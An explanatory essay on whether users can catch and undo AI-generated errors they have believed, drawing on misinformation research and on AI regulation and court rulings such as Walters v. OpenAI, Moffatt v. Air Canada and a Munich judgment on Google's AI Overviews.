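# Can users correct AI errors they have already absorbed?

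## What correcting an AI error requires of a user

Chatbots and other generative AI systems sometimes produce false statements, and users believe some of them. An *absorbed error* is a false AI output that a user has taken as true and may have reasoned from. Many rules on AI leave the remedy to the user. Lawmakers require a notice that content came from a machine, or they require *human oversight* (a legal duty to have people able to monitor an AI system and disregard or override its output), and then rely on someone to notice and reject the faulty output. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes an often tacit assumption behind transparency rules, that people who know what they are looking at can disregard it when that is in their interest. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades, mostly with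 news reports and rumours. They call any information that turns out to be false *misinformation*, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so the term covers a chatbot's mistakes.

An invented case shows what a user must be able to do to correct an AI error. Irene takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure. In April she starts a hay-fever tablet as well, and within a week she has two dizzy spells. She asks a chatbot whether the new tablet could be to blame. It tells her in four clear sentences that the two drugs interact, that the combination can make blood pressure drop suddenly, and that dizziness is the usual sign. None of this is true. Irene stops the hay-fever tablets, cancels her doctor's appointment about the dizziness, and warns her sister, who takes the same blood-pressure tablet. Ten days later a pharmacist tells her that the two drugs do not interact. She believes the pharmacist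 and goes back to the hay-fever tablets. In June she feels dizzy again. She remembers that this happened before and had something to do with mixing medicines, so she stops the hay-fever tablets for a few days and does not ring the doctor.

### Four steps between reading and deciding

**Noticing the error.** Irene has to suspect the answer before she can correct it, and two things make that less likely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Irene went to the chatbot because she expected it to know, and she checked its answer less than she would have checked a neighbour's. *Processing fluency* is how easy information is to take in. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) lists it, along with familiarity, among the cues that people treat as signs of truth.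 Four clear sentences that describe a mechanism are easy to take in whether or not the mechanism exists. Irene never noticed the error. The pharmacist did, and only because Irene happened to mention the tablets.

**Rejecting the claim.** Once someone had pointed out the error, Irene had to accept that the chatbot was wrong. Her dizziness had stopped when she stopped taking the hay-fever tablets, and she could have taken that as proof and gone on believing the chatbot. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*, which means holding on to a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited.

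**Undoing the inferences.** By the time Irene spoke to the pharmacist, she had concluded from the false claim that her dizziness was explained, her appointment was unnecessary, her sister was at risk, and she herself was perhaps the sort of person who reacts badly to combinations of medicines. Readers routinely combine what they read with what they infer to form a *situation model*, a mental picture of an event. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, connect the skill of building a coherent situation model with the ability to revise it after a retraction. The pharmacist corrected only the original claim. Nobody told Irene to rebook the appointment or ring her sister, and nobody offered another explanation for the dizzy spells.

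The *continued influence effect* is the tendency of retracted information to keep shaping people's judgments and inferences. It differs from belief perseverance in that the person may have given up the belief. Ecker and colleagues stress that people can keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning after they have accepted the correction and while they still remember it. This happens partly because correcting false evidence often does not address the beliefs that someone inferred from it, as *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Irene can accept that "these two drugs do not interact" and still believe "I react badly to mixing medicines" without contradicting herself, even though she formed the second belief only because she thought the drugs did interact.

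**Not taking the claim up again.** In June, Irene remembers the claim that the tablets do not mix, but not that it came from a chatbot. *Source monitoring* is the mental process of working out where remembered information came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* summarises the framework of the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, in which a memory does not usually carry a label specifying its origin, and people infer the source from the memory's features. Because Irene remembers discussing these two tablets with someone in a white coat, she could easily credit the pharmacist with the claim that the pharmacist denied.

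Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) call this return of a corrected belief over time *belief regression* in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. On a common account, a person who learns that a statement is false stores it with a "false" tag, as a detail of context, and may later recall the statement without the tag. In the *sleeper effect*, an older and closely related idea, a message from a disreputable source becomes more persuasive as people forget the source or stop connecting it with the message. The sleeper effect may be the bigger problem with chatbots, because a user who sensibly discounts their claims can do so only while remembering that the claims came from a chatbot.

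A rule that relies on the user works only if the same person completes all four steps in order. Suppose, generously, that nine in ten users notice an error, nine in ten of those reject it, and the other two steps have the same success rate. Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, end up free of the error. With eight in ten at each step, the share is 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a high success rate at one step, such as noticing errors, is not enough to show that the rule works. Users may also have acted on an error before correcting it. If Irene's sister has already stopped a medicine on her advice, the error still has consequences even if Irene reasons perfectly from then on.

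### Disclaimers, labels, warnings and corrections

The notices that companies and regulators attach to AI output differ in how much of this work they leave to the user. A *disclaimer* is a general notice that an AI system can make mistakes. ChatGPT's disclaimer, as quoted in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An *AI label* is a notice that AI made the content, and it doesn't indicate whether the content is true. A *specific warning* identifies one piece of content as false or fabricated. Clark and Lewandowsky's experimental materials include both a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" and a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

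An AI label on a video can give viewers nearly the same information as a specific warning. If AI fabricated the footage of a man confessing to a bribe, the footage is no evidence that he took one. But a chatbot's answer is AI-made whether it is right or wrong, so the label doesn't help Irene judge whether the answer is correct.

Corrections come after the user has encountered the claim. A *retraction* states that earlier information was false, with or without an explanation, though Ecker and colleagues use the term only for a denial without details and call the detailed version a refutation. *Debunking* is a correction that explains what was false and why. *Source-focused inoculation* comes before exposure and explains why a source such as a chatbot can mislead, for instance because it cannot distinguish accurate from inaccurate information when it generates text.

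| Notice | What Irene might have read | What it leaves her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes." | Work out which answers are wrong, then all the rest |
| AI label | "AI-generated" | The same; the label fits true answers equally well |
| Source-focused inoculation | A paragraph, before she asks, on how chatbots come to invent facts | Apply a general lesson to this answer, then all the rest |
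| Specific warning | "This answer about your tablets is false." | Believe the warning, drop what she inferred, remember it in June |
| Plain retraction | "The two drugs do not interact." | Believe it, drop what she inferred, find another cause for the dizziness, remember it in June |
| Debunking | "The two drugs do not interact; the chatbot confused one of them with another medicine. A recent change of dose is a likelier cause." | Believe it, ring her sister, rebook the appointment, remember it in June |

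### How researchers measure what remains

Nobody can tell from Irene's case alone how much the chatbot influenced her decision in June, because she might have blamed the tablets anyway. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random, so that they can attribute differences in the groups' answers to what each group read.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) describes the usual task. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event, often a warehouse fire. An early message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders were a likely cause, and a later message corrects this by stating that there were none. Participants then answer questions about the fire. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes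 the standard version, in which some participants see the false cause and its correction, some see only the false cause, and some never see the false cause.

*N* is the average score of the people who never saw the claim, *U* is that of the people who saw it uncorrected, and *C* is that of the people who saw it corrected. A higher score means more reliance on the claim. The effect of the false claim without correction is *U* − *N*, and the correction reduces that effect by *U* − *C*. *Residual influence*, the part of the effect that remains after a warning or correction, is *C* − *N*, or (*C* − *N*) / (*U* − *N*) as a share of the original effect.

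Suppose three groups read versions of Irene's story and then say what might be causing her dizziness in June. The mix of tablets is blamed by 10 per cent of those who never saw the chatbot's claim, 60 per cent of those who saw it, and 25 per cent of those who saw it corrected. The correction therefore removed 35 points of a 50-point effect, leaving 15 points, or 30 per cent of the effect. A researcher with only the last two groups would report a fall from 60 to 25 per cent, but could not tell whether the 25 per cent reflected the claim's remaining influence or what people would think without seeing it. Clark and Lewandowsky fault earlier work on deepfake warnings for comparing warned viewers with unwarned ones without a baseline. To create one, they made a version of their confession video in which slot-machine noise drowns out the incriminating words.

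How much a never-exposed group adds depends on the subject. Spearing and colleagues used an article on trickle-down economics and measured reliance by how strongly people agreed with statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. People may already have views on trickle-down economics, so a baseline is essential, and the control group read about a retiring radio host instead. In the warehouse task, almost nobody would mention gas cylinders unprompted, so Connor Desai and Reimers judged in 2018 that a never-exposed group would add little. They replaced it with a group that saw the correction without the original claim, to test whether just mentioning the cylinders was enough to make people include them in their answers.

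The choice of question matters as much as the choice of groups. If asked in June whether she believed the false claim, Irene could honestly answer no, but if asked what might be making her dizzy, she would name the tablets. Researchers call the second kind of question an *inference question*, which asks for a judgment that the false claim would affect, without mentioning the claim. A standard example from the warehouse task is "What could have caused the explosions?" Wong and colleagues give another, for a fire that an early report attributed to arson: "Would it be appropriate to punish someone for the fire?" In the warehouse task, scorers count an answer only if it states or strongly implies that the paint or the cylinders played a part; a remark about "a lot of flammable things in the shop" does not count. Separate questions test memory for the details of the report and for the correction.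 Together, the inference and memory questions let researchers distinguish a reader who missed the correction from one who remembers it but still reasons from the false claim.

A direct question also reminds people of the claim, and perhaps of its correction, as they answer. Irene had no such reminder in June. Direct questions also make it easier for participants to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Van Huijstee (2026), in the doctoral thesis *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, concludes that research which measured only belief has probably overestimated how well corrections work, because attitudes and intentions can stay the same when belief changes. However, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* cites work in which corrections had comparable effects on direct and indirect measures. Researchers therefore need an inference question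 to find out whether a correction has changed more than the stated belief.

Researchers can detect a belief that returns later only if they ask either question again after a delay, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues observe that the vast majority of misinformation studies test people immediately after the correction. Their index of belief regression is (*d* − *i*) / (*p* − *i*), where *p* is a person's belief rating before the correction, *i* is the rating immediately after it and *d* is the rating after the delay. The index measures the fraction of the correction's effect that has worn off. If Irene's belief in the interaction was 9 out of 10 before she met the pharmacist, 1 on the way home and 5 in June, her score is 4/8, or one half.

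Opinions differ on how well users correct AI errors. One view is that people who have fair warning can catch and discard them. A second is that false information keeps some of its influence after warnings and corrections, even among people who accept that it was false. A third is that corrections work if they explain the error, replace it with something true, and reach the people who absorbed it.

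## The view that a warned user can catch and discard errors

The case for relying on warned users requires only that they be better placed than anyone else to catch the errors that developers miss, and in some respects they plainly are. Irene knew which tablets she took, when she had started each of them and what else had changed that month, while the company behind the chatbot knew only what she typed. Someone who asks for a summary of a meeting they attended can quickly see that the chatbot has attributed one colleague's remarks to another, an error the developer has no way of seeing.

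For many tasks, checking an answer also takes far less effort than producing it. A programmer can run the code, and a traveller can look at the timetable. Irene could have asked the pharmacist on the first day.

Adults take advice from newspapers, relatives and internet forums that no regulator has vetted, and they have a fair claim to decide for themselves whether to take a chatbot's advice too. The alternative might well be a chatbot that refuses any question it could get wrong, which would not help someone who feels dizzy late at night when the pharmacy is shut.

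No developer can remove every error. Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia relied on this point in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a libel case over a ChatGPT answer. She wrote that if a developer were liable merely because it knew its model could make mistakes, it "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", however much care it took (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, adds that companies have a reason to invest in warnings and accuracy if they can cite those efforts in their defense, and that journalists have a reason to check a chatbot's answers if they cannot blame it for the errors they repeat.

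The arguments about adult judgment and unavoidable error concern who should bear the risk, and they would hold even if users caught very few errors. Only the arguments about context and how easy checking is give any reason to expect that users will catch errors.

Even if checking an answer is easy, a disclaimer does not tell users which answers to check. The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Oumi found that the summaries were right 91 per cent of the time with the Gemini 3 model. At that rate, a user has to check about eleven answers to find one error. The links that come with a summary are of limited help, because for 56 per cent of the correct answers the linked pages did not support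 the answer. A careful user could follow the links, fail to confirm a true answer, and discard it. Most people will sensibly check only answers that matter a lot or look odd, so a false answer that looks normal will get through unless the stakes are high enough to prompt a check.

### What legal texts make possible and what they take for granted

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Under point (b), they must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" towards automation bias. Under point (d), they must be able to decide not to use the system in a given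 situation, or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". The other three points cover understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output and stopping it.

These provisions help a recruiter see that a ranking of job applicants is wrong and give them the power to set it aside. But Article 14 does not oblige the recruiter to use that power, or the provider to measure how often recruiters let a bad ranking stand. Under the article, oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks", particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. That aim depends on the assumption that people who know about automation bias are less subject to it, at least enough to use their power when it matters.

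For one kind of system the legislators asked for more. Where a system for remote biometric identification has matched a person, for instance by face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Here a human check has to happen, where elsewhere in Article 14 it only has to be possible. (Even this duty falls away for police, migration, border and asylum uses if the law considers it disproportionate.)

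Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted that summer postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The Act's transparency rules do apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 50* text, chatbot providers must make sure people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, or who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026. For systems on the market before then, the marking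 rule applies only from 2 December 2026.

These duties let readers know that a machine produced the content, but none of them concerns whether it is true. The European Commission goes further and links this knowledge to believing the right things. Its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page states that the notice will let people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". That is reasonable for a deepfake, but calibration is the wrong skill for catching errors in a chatbot's answers. If 91 per cent of AI Overviews are accurate, a reader who gives each one 91 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but still cannot tell which ones are wrong.

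Two exceptions in Article 50 show what sort of people the drafters had in mind. A chatbot needs no notice if its nature is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Published text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects people with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately, so spell-checking does not count as review. In this second case, the law leaves the checking to an editor, who has the expertise, the time and the legal responsibility, rather than to the reader.

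Under American law, some medical software can be exempt from regulation as a device partly because a clinician can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided that it meets four criteria. The software must not process medical images or certain kinds of signal, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health care professional's decisions rather than direct them. Fourth, its maker must intend it for "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not "rely primarily" on them.

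The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the latest guidance on these criteria, dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It recommends, but does not require, that the software or its labelling name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on what data. It also recommends that the output flag anything missing or unexpected in the particular patient's record. A clinician with all this information can review a recommendation, but the fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends and provides, not on whether clinicians actually do the review. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, which is the closest it comes to asking how clinicians behave.

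Still, the FDA is more careful about the limits of human review than the statute alone suggests. Under its guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under urgency, and that it can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. The FDA is less cautious about software that gives a single recommendation, such as one specific antibiotic. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that otherwise qualifies. Unlike a ranked list, a single recommendation does not remind the doctor that there are alternatives.

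The exemption also covers only software for professionals. The FDA lists software that alerts a pharmacist to drug interactions as an example of what can be exempt from device regulation. Software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products. The American rule therefore relies on a trained reader who has time and can see the software's reasoning. Irene hardly fits that description, although her pharmacist fits it fairly well.

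### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, against Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State. According to AEI's account of the judgment, Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents. He tried the link twice more, and it produced a summary of a complaint against Mark Walters, a radio host, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Walters had no part in the real case, and nobody had accused him of anything. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT responded that its knowledge cutoff was September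 2021, well before the foundation sued. Within about 90 minutes Riehl knew that ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and he never published it.

He had been warned. According to a court filing by OpenAI, a line under the text box at the time read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." A notice at login warned of "misleading or incorrect information", and the terms of use made users responsible for verifying anything they published.

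Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. Judge Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024 without explaining why, then granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, ending the case without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists three independent reasons for her ruling.

The most relevant one concerns meaning. A statement is defamatory only if its reader could take it as fact, and Cason held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken this statement as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about that period. He had also seen the disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses".

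Her next reason was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had not rebutted an expert who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Cason counted "robust and recurrent warnings to users" as part of the reasonable care that OpenAI had taken, in a passage quoted in Bar & Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. As a public figure, Walters also had to show actual malice, roughly that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he had no evidence of that.

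The last reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered none, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. He would have lost on this ground alone, regardless of Cason's view of disclaimers.

Riehl was better equipped than an ordinary user to catch the error. He had the text of the real complaint. He also sat on the foundation's board, so he was especially likely to find it strange that the foundation was accusing Walters, its own East Coast media spokesman, of embezzlement. He had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, and as an editor he had a professional reason to check. OpenAI called the output "obviously erroneous" in a heading of its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), and to Riehl it probably was. It would have been much less obvious to a local reporter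 who had no link to the foundation and only the web address. Irene had the disclaimer but none of Riehl's other advantages.

The case is also weaker evidence for warnings than it first appears. Riehl ignored the most specific warnings and kept pasting the link after ChatGPT responded that it could not read it. OpenAI's expert, quoted in a summary of the case by the lawyer Yaron Dori, partly blamed the false output on Riehl's "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings about its limitations". Riehl still caught the error, but nobody can say how much he owed to the disclaimers and how much to what he already knew. He also caught it before he believed it, so he had no inferences to undo and no false memory to guard against later.

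None of this makes the ruling wrong. In a libel case about one message to one reader, it makes sense to ask how that reader understood it, and Cason tied her conclusion to a reader in his position. The problem is applying that conclusion more broadly. According to the post on Goldman's blog, if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind are moot. A year after the ruling, a post on the media-law blog Inforrm expressed doubt that courts would keep giving disclaimers the same weight. As AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, more of them will take its answers as fact despite any disclaimer, making it harder to argue that a reasonable user would not.

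### Courts that did not expect users to check

A Canadian tribunal had already considered the case of a user who did believe a chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund but did not get it.

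In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer claimed negligent misrepresentation over a false statement by the airline's chatbot. To succeed, he had to have relied on the statement, and that reliance had to be reasonable. Air Canada argued that the right information was available elsewhere on its site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers answered that the airline had not explained "why customers should have to double-check information" from one part of its website against another. Air Canada also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission." He awarded the customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

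Checking would have taken one click, and Rivers still found it reasonable for the customer not to do it. The decision mentions no disclaimer, so he did not decide whether one would have changed this. Air Canada cited terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never produced the text, so he had no contractual defence to assess. *Moffatt* rejects a customer's duty to double-check what a company says about its own rules, and a user who asks a general-purpose chatbot about somebody else's lawsuit is in a different position.

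Google made a more direct version of the warned-user argument in a German court, after its AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves, and that people generally knew "that information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted". In a judgment of 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims about the publishers.

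The court's reasons, as The Decoder reports them, bear directly on this view. People are not normally freed from liability for a statement because further research could disprove it. The court found the overview "understandable on its own" and compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never turn to the article. It also observed that Google's argument, if true, would greatly reduce the value of the product. That seems right, because people use a summary so that they do not have to read the pages behind it. A company that offers a summary for that purpose is badly placed to reply, when it turns out wrong, that they should have read the pages. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly argues that a company should not be able to choose, to suit itself, when to stand by its chatbot's statements and when to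 disown them.

The ruling is limited evidence about disclaimers. The court noted that the overview did not mention that its content might be unreliable. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a commentary on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno also stresses the lack of a visible warning. The judges rejected the idea that everybody already knows AI makes mistakes, but they did not have to decide what effect a prominent notice beside the false sentence would have had. The order is also an interim injunction, and in June Google stressed that it was not final and repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

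The Munich case is the closer match to *Walters*, because in both an AI system invented wrongdoing by a third party and the company pointed to what users knew. The courts differed over which user to consider. Cason considered one identified reader, Riehl, who had a board seat and a copy of the complaint. The Munich judges had to consider anyone who might type a publisher's name into Google. Of the things that protected Riehl, that reader has only the general knowledge that AI can be wrong, and the judges did not think that was enough.

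Other German courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems produce, or accepted that they could be. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling of September 2025 under competition law, a Hamburg ruling from the same month on a chatbot's fabrication, and a May 2026 ruling from the higher regional court in Hamm under the law on unfair competition. In Vetrugno's summary, these rulings concern whether a company is responsible for its system's output, a slightly different question from whether a warning can excuse the company. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

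## The view that false information keeps its influence after correction

Frederick Riehl caught ChatGPT's invented accusation before he believed it. Psychologists who research correction mostly study people who believed a false claim and then learned it was false. Since the 1970s, they have repeatedly found that such claims still influence people somewhat after correction. If the same holds for a chatbot's errors, telling users the truth does not fully undo the effects of those errors.

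### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published an experiment that much of the later work copies. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe it in detail in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* because they set out to repeat it. American psychology students read a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire at their own pace. Everyone learned that the fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet's wiring. One group then read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in that closet, and some messages later that the closet had been empty before the fire. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty, so both groups ended with the same correct information.

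The students then answered open questions about what they remembered and how they interpreted the fire. The two groups remembered about equally well, but the students who had read about the flammable materials mentioned them far more often when explaining what had happened. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010), people might argue that the fire was so intense because of the volatile materials, or that the insurer might refuse to pay because of the negligence. They gave such answers even though they later remembered that the closet had been empty.

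Psychologists express a difference like this as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here *d* was 1.52, which is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who had read the false claim would rely on it more than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 86 times in 100. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50 times in 100.

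Johnson and Seifert also found that the false claim influenced readers less when the retraction came with another explanation for the fire. Laurent and colleagues give an example of such an explanation, that the fire was due to a criminal act rather than negligence. A reader who learns only that the closet was empty still has no explanation for the explosions.

The design leaves room for doubt because the control group never read about flammable materials, while the other group read about them in both the false message and the retraction. The materials may have come to mind simply because the students had seen the words. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this with a control group that read the correction about paint and gas cylinders but never the false claim. According to Laurent and colleagues, in two experiments this group mentioned the paint and cylinders as often as the group that had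 read the false claim first. Connor Desai and Reimers still took the result as a sign of continued influence, since mentioning the materials was apparently enough to get people reasoning with them. Laurent and colleagues object that it could equally mean that the correction had removed the false claim's effect and that people would have mentioned such things anyway. They also point out that participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have helped them absorb the correction better than usual.

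In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert compared information that supplied the causal structure of a story with the same content mentioned in passing. People kept using the causal information in their inferences after it had been discredited, but did not use the incidental information. Mere mention was therefore not enough in that study, and the two sets of results have not been fully reconciled. The disagreement matters for chatbots because a chatbot's answer to "why am I dizzy?" supplies the kind of causal information that people kept using.

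Laurent and colleagues ran their own version online with 44 French speakers, using closed questions. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false claim. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave the matching answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group. Someone with no opinion would have given them 15. The effect appeared again, but at *d* = 0.69 it was less than half the original size. With so few participants, the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 1.29.

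That is a success by the standards of the field, where one large project reproduced only 35 of 97 earlier findings. Looser repetitions, with other stories and with Chinese and Australian readers, have also found the effect. Its size is less certain.

### Two accounts of what goes wrong

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) sets out the two explanations that dominate the debate. On the *model-updating account*, people build the false claim into their situation model of the fire while they are reading. There it explains the explosions, the smoke and the likely row with the insurer. When the retraction arrives, they revise the model only in part, because removing the cause takes effort and leaves a gap in the story that people find implausible and uncomfortable. Later they answer questions from a model that still contains some of the claim.

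Johnson and Seifert describe an older version of this idea in *Memory and Discredited Information*. On that view, people have an editing problem because they draw inferences from a false claim before it is discredited and cannot later find and change all of those inferences.

On the *retrieval-failure account*, the problem arises later, when people answer a question or make a decision. They have both the claim and its retraction in memory. A cue brings the claim to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes deliberate effort, which sometimes fails.

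If incomplete updating explains the continued influence, a false claim should persist most when it is central to the story, and a replacement cause should help by filling the gap the correction leaves. Experiments support both predictions, although Hey and colleagues note that some influence often remains even with a replacement. If failed retrieval explains it, a claim should persist most when it is familiar and people remember the retraction poorly, and there is evidence for this too. The accounts are compatible, since the same person could both update incompletely and fail to retrieve the retraction.

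*Working memory* is the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. People with more of it should be better at fitting a correction into what they have already read, so if false information keeps its influence because people fail to update, it should influence them less. Wong and colleagues report that some studies find this and others find no link. Their own study tracked the eye movements of 74 students and found that they put extra effort into reading the corrective information, which counts against the idea that people simply skim past a correction. Better readers were also less influenced by the retracted claim.

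The two accounts suggest different remedies for Irene. If she never finished updating, the pharmacist needed to give her another cause for the dizzy spells at the counter. If she failed to recall the retraction, she needed a reminder in June, since she might have forgotten a better explanation given ten days after the chatbot's answer, along with the rest of the correction.

### When readers learn that a source is unreliable

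Hey and colleagues published an experiment in September 2026 that compares the two accounts by varying when people learn how far to trust a source. The final sample of 435 native English speakers in the UK, aged 18 to 32, read eight short paragraphs online about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the third paragraph, a named reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping toxic waste. In the sixth, another reporter said there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory met all standards.

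A 30-word description presented each reporter either as a journalist, with an example of accurate reporting, or as a blogger, with an example of false or misleading reporting. Half the participants read the description just before the reporter's statement. The others read the statement first, then answered nine questions about the situation, and only then learned whether the reporter was a journalist or a blogger. The questions asked for opinions on matters such as the health risk of drinking the water and the likely legal consequences. All participants answered them once after the accusation and again after the retraction, so the researchers could measure each person's situation model before and after the correction. Earlier studies had only inferred what was in people's models.

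Participants spent the next 45 minutes on sums, reasoning tasks and *The Great Gatsby*, then rated six statements. One statement repeated the accusation, and the other five followed from it, for example that the company should take responsibility for the incident.

By then everyone had known for some time which reporters were credible. If continued influence depends on what people can retrieve when they answer, credibility should have mattered in both halves of the sample. If it depends on the mental model they built as they read, credibility should have mattered only to those who learned about it early enough to use it while reading.

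The source's credibility mattered only to people who learned about it in time. Among them, an accusation from a journalist kept more influence than one from a blogger, and a retraction from a journalist removed more of that influence. The accuser's credibility accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in final agreement with the accusation, and the retractor's for about 12 per cent. Among people who learned afterwards, each accounted for less than 1 per cent, and their answers were five to six times as likely if credibility had no effect as if it had one.

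The second group knew that the accuser was an unreliable blogger before they read the retraction. This could have led them to drop the accusation more readily, but it did not. Before they learned anything about the accuser, they took the accusation about as seriously as people who knew that it came from a reliable journalist.

This is strong evidence for the updating account and is hard to explain by retrieval alone. Hey and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the second group had forgotten after 45 minutes which reporter was which. They think this unlikely, but the experiment did not test it, because participants could see the descriptions again when they rated the reporters' credibility at the end.

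The updating account didn't explain everything either. Among people who learned about credibility first, what they thought before the retraction and what they thought after it independently predicted their final answers, about equally strongly. Hey and colleagues suggest that these readers made a new version of their model without overwriting the old one, and later drew on both. If that is right, Irene could leave the pharmacy with a good new understanding of her tablets and still draw on the chatbot's version in June.

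A user who reads an answer, works out what it means for them, and then notices the disclaimer underneath is in much the same position as the people who learned about the blogger too late. This evidence suggests that the disclaimer would do little to change what the user had already concluded. But Hey and colleagues did not test a disclaimer, and the two situations differ in several ways.

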